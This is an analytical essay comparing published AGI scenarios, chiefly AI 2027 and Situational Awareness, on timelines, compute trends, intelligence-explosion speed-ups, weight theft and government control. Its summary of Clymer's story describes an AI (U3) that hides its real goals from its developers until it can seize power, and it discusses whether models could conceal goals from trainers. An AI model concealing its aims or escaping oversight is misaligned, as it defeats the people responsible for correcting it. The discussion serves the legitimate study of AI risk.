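# AI 2027, Situational Awareness and other AGI scenarios compared

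## The scenarios and how commentators have grouped them

AGI scenarios are written accounts of how artificial general intelligence might arrive and what would follow. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers who had worked at AI companies or on AI safety published long scenarios that were unusually specific about dates, money and how governments would act. The two best known are *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), a story with dated events and two endings by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues.

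The accounts share a chain of events. Companies build AGI within a few years and set it to work on AI research. The AI then improves its own successors, so progress speeds up sharply, which writers in this field call an intelligence explosion. This leads to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Whether people stay in charge then depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and follow the rules its developers intend.

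Each text sets a different threshold for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for full automation of labor. Changing the definition moved the median by 69 years within a single survey, so a date in one scenario does not carry over directly to another.

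### The texts

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published an earlier, lower-effort scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". He and his colleagues say it got many things wrong, but it correctly anticipated $100 million training runs, sweeping export controls on AI chips, chain-of-thought (where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers) and inference scaling (where developers use more computing power when a model answers). They cite this record as a reason to take AI 2027 seriously, and it is some reason, although they compiled the list of correct predictions themselves.

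Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, according to the national security site Lawfare. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gave the length as 165 pages and 50,000 words. Aschenbrenner argues from trends, without characters or a plot, and measures those trends in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases. In the first essay, he extends the trends behind OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". The second essay covers the path from AGI to superintelligence. The next four cover obstacles and dangers: building the data centers, keeping secrets from Chinese spies, alignment, and the contest between democracies and authoritarian states. The last two pieces are an essay on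 The Project, his name for the government-led AGI effort he expected by 2027 or 2028, and a short closing chapter.

Aschenbrenner lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". He thanks friends for comments on drafts but describes no formal exercise for testing the argument. When he announced the series, he said that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". He also has a financial stake in the thesis, since he runs a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, that bets on it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, reported that the fund was up 88.5 percent for the year through September 2026 even after a 65 percent loss in the third quarter, and that a 167-page letter to its investors, dated November 24, renewed the forecasts.

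*AI 2027* was published on April 3, 2025. Four of its five authors did the forecasting. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting program. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote their material to make it readable. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American developer is ahead. Its competitors are three to nine months behind.

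The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and wrote it all again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations of the kind that militaries use) and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. This procedure requires each step to follow from the one before, which a trend line alone does not, but it can't show whether the players' starting premises are correct.

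Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they reached the "race" ending of AI 2027 first, without trying to reach any particular conclusion. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending over several iterations because they wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

The title AI 2027 causes a misunderstanding about when its authors expected AGI, which they tried to clear up in a note of November 22, 2025. When they published, 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of existing, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail into the future. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the following decades. The most likely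 year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25 percent, and the median falls at the end of 2029. If 2027 passes without AGI, the authors will have been wrong about the most likely year, but they already thought AGI would probably take longer.

Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim. In *Parting Thoughts* (2024), the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls the series "the single most likely scenario" for the decade, though the most likely of many detailed scenarios could still be unlikely. He also grants that he has almost certainly got important parts wrong and that the error bars are very large.

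*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by Joshua Clymer, a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, is a shorter and darker story that was in circulation by February 2025, about two months before *AI 2027* appeared. It follows U3, an AI that develops from the computer-using models of early 2025 through repeated self-improvement. Employees worry that they can no longer follow its reasoning, but their company, under commercial and geopolitical pressure, largely ignores them, and U3 hides its real goals until it can take over. The mechanisms are much the same as in *AI 2027*, but Clymer makes a far weaker claim, presenting the story as a "worst nightmare" and expressly not as a prediction. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution ran an AI-narrated version in *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* and described the story as "fictional yet plausible".

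The most recent of these works is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released on July 9, 2026. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo are again co-authors, joined by Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander contributed some of the writing but chose not to be listed as an author, partly to be freer to discuss it in public, as Alexander explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's launch post.

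*Plan A* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It takes the form of a scenario because it argues that most proposals for AI policy fail once somebody tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world in which they work. It calls this test scenario scrutiny and applies it to its own proposal first. Under the ground rule Alexander described, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart America when it has reason to.

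### Forecasts, stories and recommendations

These works read alike because each confidently narrates future years, but an event that counts against one may not count against another.

Commentators can check a forecast directly against later events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5x means it moved half as fast. This still requires some judgment, since the aggregate depends on whether one averages over categories or over individual predictions, and here the graders were also the forecasters. An argued essay takes more preparation because someone must first extract its checkable claims. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the AI model Claude to extract the claims in *Situational Awareness* and compare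 the key ones with the evidence as of March 2026. Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 is easy to mark because it has a number and a date, but later measurements can't settle his view that "America must lead", which is advice.

Clymer does not expect events to move as fast as the scenario describes, so a ten-year delay would not undermine it. Critics can more usefully question the individual steps, such as whether a model could conceal its goals from the people who train it, or whether a company under pressure would really proceed despite the warnings. A story of this kind works as long as each necessary step is possible, even if the whole sequence never happens.

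*Plan A* is even harder to score, because most of its predictions are conditional. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to carry out the plan as written, but it does stand behind the effects the scenario shows if they did. If no government ever tries the plan, those predictions can't be tested. Critics can still look for a missing or broken step, as a reader did in a comment below the AI Futures Project's launch post, objecting that *Plan A* omits the case in which Washington takes over the AI companies. They can also produce a better plan. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo wants the document to serve as a minimum that politicians' proposals should have to beat. *Plan A* also contains some ordinary forecasts, which can be scored like any others. The main one is that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years.

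A forecast can influence the events it predicts, a problem that Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity and list among the limitations of current methods. *AI 2027* addresses it in a footnote, which a participant quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Se Gyges' response to AI 2027*. The footnote mentions people who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and denies doing so: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" *Situational Awareness* could not make the same denial, because it predicts a race with China and also urges the United States to win it.

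### The groupings

Commentators have grouped these works in at least five ways. They often disagree about which works belong together, mostly because they use different criteria.

The most familiar grouping is by speed of change. It contrasts *AI 2027* with "AI as Normal Technology", an essay of April 2025 in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) discussed the two together that June. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, noted that the columnist Ezra Klein had used the same two papers to represent different views of the technology. *Situational Awareness* can represent the fast view equally well. David Wallace-Wells (2025), in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, an essay for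 the *New York Times*, named it the big AI text of 2024 and offered the "far more modest" Normal Technology essay as a candidate for 2025. The Substack essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces *AI 2027* back through Aschenbrenner to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, because all three anticipate an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare their view with *AI 2027* in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. But in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe a good deal of agreement about the near term. Both camps hold that AI is mostly a normal, tool-like technology until strong AGI exists, if it ever does, and that high benchmark scores do not mean a system can automate real jobs. On this account, they disagree about what would happen after strong AGI arrived.

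Sarma and colleagues sort views on AGI into three types by the expected mechanism of progress. "Scaling maximalists" think that more computing power, applied to today's kinds of model and combined with AI-assisted research, will yield AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. The RAND review names *AI 2027* as the most detailed public statement of this position and also refers readers to Aschenbrenner. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning, the technique behind current models, is sound but insufficient. Some of them expect targeted improvements to deliver AGI in the 2030s or 2040s; others think it will require a more radical departure and may not arrive until the 2050s or later. The AI scientist Yann LeCun falls into this type because he argues that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan.

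The third type, the "economic skeptics", may accept early dates for the technology itself but still expect regulation, slow-moving organizations and public opposition to hold back economic transformation until the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects show up in society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The review bases this type mainly on Narayanan and Kapoor, so it presents them as less directly opposed to *AI 2027* than newspapers do.

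RAND calls the three categories ideal types and expects individuals to straddle them. Aschenbrenner does so slightly. The review defines a scaling maximalist as someone who regards better algorithms as incidental compared with computing power, but Aschenbrenner credits each with about half an order of magnitude of progress a year.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, links *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* to different doctrines. It sorts experts by how much they expect AI to transform the world and, among those who expect superintelligence soon, by whether they think its makers can keep control of it. The "dominance doctrine", for which the paper relies heavily on Aschenbrenner, holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will control it and gain a decisive military and economic advantage over everyone else. The "extinction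 doctrine", for which the paper cites the race ending of *AI 2027*, holds that humanity will lose control. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order.

Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they have a stake in the question of control. Their placement of individual writers is also less precise than the categories themselves. They say Aschenbrenner fits "relatively cleanly" into one category, but within a few sentences they cite his essay on alignment as an example of a dominance thinker who moves toward the extinction doctrine when he considers how control might fail. They also use only one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. The classification of Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, depends heavily on which question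 is used for sorting. Sarma and colleagues treat him as an example of scaling maximalism because of his early dates, while Amadori and colleagues place his essay on the benefits of AI under the replacement doctrine because the world it describes still has jobs to lose and states to govern.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner had already grouped people by what they want done about AGI. In *Parting Thoughts* he describes two camps he considers unserious. The "doomers" foresaw AGI early, but he thinks their proposals, such as an indefinite pause, are unworkable. The "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, want progress at full speed, and he thinks they deny the risks only because they do not really believe in AGI. Between them he puts his own position, "AGI realism", which has three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and the dangers are real but manageable. He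 says the smartest people in the field have converged on this position.

The chapter came out ten months before *AI 2027*, so it does not classify that team as a group. In the team's later work, the AI Futures Project recommends an international deal with shared research and enforced limits, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks American leadership is "the only path to safe AGI". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* cited *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* as examples of short timelines that AI safety people seemed to view favorably, but added that only *Situational Awareness* had drawn criticism for feeding an arms race.

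*On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a blog post of November 29, 2026 (Varun, 2026), groups people by social circle. It treats Aschenbrenner as representative of a "West Coast attitude" and borrows a label from the writer Max Read, "AGI/ASI true believers", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. Varun relies largely on Aschenbrenner's social ties: he used to work at OpenAI, shares office space with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and is married to Amodei's chief of staff. Varun acknowledges that Silicon Valley has intellectual divides but gives them less weight than the conviction that the technology is coming. Varun argues that this conviction, held by a small number of people, now steers much of the technology's development.

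## From computing power to superintelligence

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both estimate first how soon AI will be able to do AI research, and then how much it will speed that research up. Their methods are nearly the same, and they differ mainly on how large the speed-up gets.

### Aschenbrenner's count

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A new training method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the hardware counts as much as a tenfold increase in hardware.

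The physical computing power used in a training run is measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the largest runs, that number had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or roughly threefold, a year for a decade and a half. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency also improves by about 0.5 OOMs a year, based partly on a 2022 estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu for image recognition. Because OOMs are exponents, the two rates add up to one OOM a year, or four OOMs (a 10,000-fold increase) in the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

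Aschenbrenner's own best guess is about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, with a range of three to six, because he thought spending on data centers might beat the trend. That would roughly match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he estimates at 4.5 to 6 OOMs and likens to a preschooler growing into a smart high schooler. He argues that another step of that size should produce models that outperform PhDs. The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak point of this argument, and he admits it is highly imperfect. We can use the trends to estimate roughly how much effective compute to expect, but not how much it takes to replace a researcher.

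Aschenbrenner adds "unhobbling" to the OOMs. The term means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. On one set of agent tasks from the evaluator METR, the raw GPT-4 model scored 5 percent, the version OpenAI released scored 20 percent, and later versions with better training and tools scored nearly 40 percent. Aschenbrenner expected the biggest gains to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, and he saw no deep reason why it could not learn to continue for months. He expected that a chatbot that could also use a computer and knew something about the company it worked for would become a "drop-in remote worker".

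He also wrote that the count could fail because developers had already trained on much of the usable internet, and repeating the same data stops helping after about 16 passes. He expected them to find a way around this, but saw "a very real chance things stall out".

The second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, assumes that AI can already do the whole job of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company. He claims only a tenfold increase in speed from this millionfold increase in effort, so ten years of algorithmic progress, at 0.5 OOMs a year, would take one year or less. Those five OOMs would amount to another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from AGI.

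The discount is so steep because researchers have to run experiments, and the automated ones would have no more chips for this than the humans did. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck. He answers that automated researchers would waste far less computing power, and colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. That is thin support for a number so important to the argument. He credits his friend James Bradbury with the best counterargument he has heard, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which would be surprising if extra effort helped this much. Aschenbrenner also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. In that case he would expect the tenfold speed-up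 in 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

### The multiplier in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that hardware and algorithms each supply about half of current progress. In their story, training runs grow from GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁷ for Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025, and 4×10²⁷ for its successor, Agent-1. Agent-1's training run is 200 times the size of GPT-4's, an increase of 2.3 OOMs. Aschenbrenner expected hardware to grow by two to three OOMs, but not until the end of 2027, about two years later.

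For the second step, AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with and without AI help. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments, so it stays far below the speed-up in writing code. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

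The multiplier leaves out hardware, so overall progress speeds up by less. In June 2027 algorithms improve at 10 times their normal speed while computing power still grows at its normal speed. The average of the two is 5.5, which the scenario gives as about 5. The last column below repeats this calculation for the other dates. The multipliers for November and December come from the summary page of AI 2027.

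| Date in the scenario | Stage | Multiplier (algorithms) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists human researchers | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the top research engineers | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | AI does most of the research | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outclasses every human researcher | 50 | 25.5 |
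| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | about 125 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 | about 1,000 |

In AI 2027, the fictional company reaches a progress multiplier of 10 in June. That is a decade of progress in a year, which is as far as Aschenbrenner's estimate goes, though he thought it was conservative. By September the multiplier is 50.

But a large multiplier doesn't guarantee a large total gain. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers reached diminishing returns. How far an intelligence explosion goes depends on how many improvements remain to be found, which nobody has measured.

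AI 2027 based its date for the superhuman coder mainly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling kept getting faster, AI would complete tasks that take a person years, with 80 percent reliability, by March 2027. For each later milestone, AI 2027 estimated how long humans alone would need and then shortened the time to allow for AI help. It said the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

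Clymer's timetable is faster still. His story covers about two years from early 2025, so the takeover would come around the time OpenBrain automates coding in AI 2027.

### The objection from slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if models improve quickly, because technologies take time to spread. New methods have to be invented, turned into products and then adopted, and each stage has its own speed limit. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn from crashes.

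The AI 2027 team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. They also point out that the scenario depends on just three adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military.

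This is a good answer for the intelligence explosion. The feedback loop runs inside one company, whose staff are keen to use the newest model and need nobody's permission, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not interrupt it. Slow adoption would still limit the effects on jobs and growth in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI can't become generally capable in a laboratory because it needs feedback from the real world. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so there is no reason to think slow learning is a law of nature. That example shows that faster learning is possible, but it leaves open whether automated researchers would discover how to achieve it within a year.

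*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two teams published in Asterisk in November 2025, defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. Both teams agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team said they agreed "only barely".

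Narayanan and Kapoor have since given recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, a larger place in their argument. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say they take the possibility seriously and want to test it. They see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This fits the order of events in AI 2027, where AI automates coding first and "research taste", the knack of choosing what to study, last. The two accounts differ on how much time will pass between those steps.

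### Changing dates

The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later for most of a year and have since moved earlier again. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. He suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. According to Asterisk, the medians for strong AGI at publication were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By November 2025 they were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

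A year later Kokotajlo was more confident again. In a podcast that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. The other guest was Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, whose earlier estimate of algorithmic progress Aschenbrenner had used. Patel summarized their main disagreement as the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20 percent (he said "10-20%" over the next three years) and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

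Erdil doubts the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed but AI keeps finding better ways to use them until it has gained many OOMs. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give the idea much credence, and his median for full automation is 2040. Aschenbrenner conceded the same bottleneck in 2024, with a different guess about its size. Both guests thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one warrants a serious plan.

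### The record so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the measures they had predicted was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. In July, after a preliminary look at newer data, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At the 65 percent rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, they changed those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

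The results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters decided their starting estimate had been too high.

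That last measure matters most for an intelligence explosion, and there is newer evidence on it. According to 晓静's article for Tencent's technology news service, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help. Outsiders can do little to check these figures. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

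In his November 2026 letter to investors, Aschenbrenner used the estimate to conclude that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before and AI overall 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Those two ranges match AI 2027's formula exactly, and in the scenario the multiplier rises from 2 to 3 around January 2027. If he is right, the real speed-up is close to the fictional one. He also cites much larger increases, such as Anthropic engineers each delivering more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. Compared with the two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress, these mostly show how little of the extra labor turns into progress.

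Aschenbrenner's investor letter forecasts about three years of AI progress in 2027 alone, according to Faisal, and "full-on superintelligence in 2028", as quoted in Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner also expects the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The letter's forecast of AI progress is slower than AI 2027's. With hardware growing normally, three years of progress in one year requires a multiplier of 5, which OpenBrain passes by June in the AI 2027 scenario.

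METR's time horizons provide a more independent check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four-month doubling time the AI 2027 team had started with. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They were also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, which is some evidence against the widening gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

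Even so, 27 hours is far short of the years-long tasks that AI 2027 forecasts for March 2027. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching one year takes a little over six more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in autumn 2028, but with 50 percent reliability rather than the scenario's 80 percent. The date could be earlier if the doubling speeds up again or if companies have much stronger unreleased models. The AI 2027 team was also unsure how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. On the public trend, though, March 2027 looks too early by a year or more.

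### Smaller training runs than either expected

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. AI 2027 had its leading company using 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 and 4×10²⁷ soon afterward, so these Claude models used less than a tenth of the first figure and less than a fortieth of the second. Aschenbrenner's trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year also overshoots, giving about 6×10²⁶ FLOP three years after GPT-4.

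Kaplan's figure covers only Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the figure, that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The figure agrees with the February grading, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had yet trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025.

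Both scenarios assumed that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to AI progress. If models have come this far on much smaller training runs, algorithms must have contributed more than half, and Kaplan says they have dominated recent progress. This makes an intelligence explosion look easier, because automated researchers can speed up algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for 80 percent of progress, a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress raises the overall pace 8.2 times, compared with 5.5 times under an even split.

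But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If recent gains depended on companies having ever more computing power for experiments, then automated researchers with a fixed supply would slow down much as Erdil expects. A small training run can't show whether they did, because its FLOP count leaves out the experiments that came before it.

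## The race with China and government control of AI companies

If automated researchers need chips for their experiments, the country with the most chips can run the fastest intelligence explosion. Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both start with the United States ahead of China. Both also say that American companies guard their secrets badly, that China will try to steal model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), and that a lead of a few months could decide a conflict.

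In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on China, Aschenbrenner supports the claim about leads with the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give about the same advantage as the coalition had. He thinks even a lead of months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, since a few months might then separate human-level systems from far superhuman ones. If progress is closer to Erdil's slower forecast, a lead of months would matter much less.

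### Stolen weights and scarce chips

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's computing power has doubled in a year to the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips. A little over half of the increase comes from Huawei, 30 percent from smuggling and the rest from legal imports.

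In AI 2027, Chinese planners believe they may get only one chance to steal a full set of weights, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They therefore wait for a better model than Agent-1 and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of a three-terabyte file from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because China has already disconnected its main data center from outside networks.

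The theft does not let China catch up. By August 2027 China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain alone and 70 percent for all American companies together. DeepCent is running the stolen model but progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips.

Aschenbrenner thinks theft would matter much more. A stolen automated researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion, and if China took fewer precautions, it could finish first. He also doubts that a shortage of chips would hold China back for long. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and he expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips would. China had built about as much new generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Much of the disagreement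 about stolen weights is therefore about whether China can make enough chips to use them.

### The Project

Aschenbrenner expects the race to put the US government in charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. In the scenario he describes in *IV. The Project*, models and revenues keep growing until there are some frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems by itself. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence is close, perhaps partly because Chinese spies are discovered inside the leading companies. Congress then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the companies "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

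Situational Awareness says government control doesn't have to mean literal nationalization. The companies might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers. It notes that such an arrangement would still be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since no private company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses on their own, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

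Aschenbrenner cites March 2020 as evidence that a government can move this fast. Within weeks, Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10 percent of GDP on it. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Both cases show a slow government suddenly mobilizing, but an epidemic and a world war are hard to dispute, and it isn't clear that a demonstration of AI hacking would be as convincing.

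Aschenbrenner also argues that the government should be in charge. He thinks no private company can keep out Chinese intelligence without help from American intelligence agencies, including vetting and constant monitoring of researchers. He wants elected governments, with their courts and laws, to command something this powerful. He expects competing companies to rush through the intelligence explosion, whereas a single project could delay a training run by three months if the safety tests looked ambiguous. And he thinks only the United States could lead a nonproliferation regime, in which other countries would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up building their own and accepted limits on how they used it.

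Aschenbrenner nevertheless calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. The reasons for wanting it support that forecast only if officials share them and manage to act on them. He is confident that officials will share them but less sure that they will manage to act, since he expects the government to be late and clumsy and says hardly anyone has worked out how to organize The Project.

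*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on 12 months of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and people at the leading AI companies. It concluded that a national superintelligence project would not be easy to set up or secure. An official US commission on economic and security relations with China had already called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

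### Government in AI 2027

In AI 2027, the Chinese government does roughly what Aschenbrenner expects the American government to do. In mid-2026, the General Secretary starts to nationalize AI research. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a secure zone with staff housing at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

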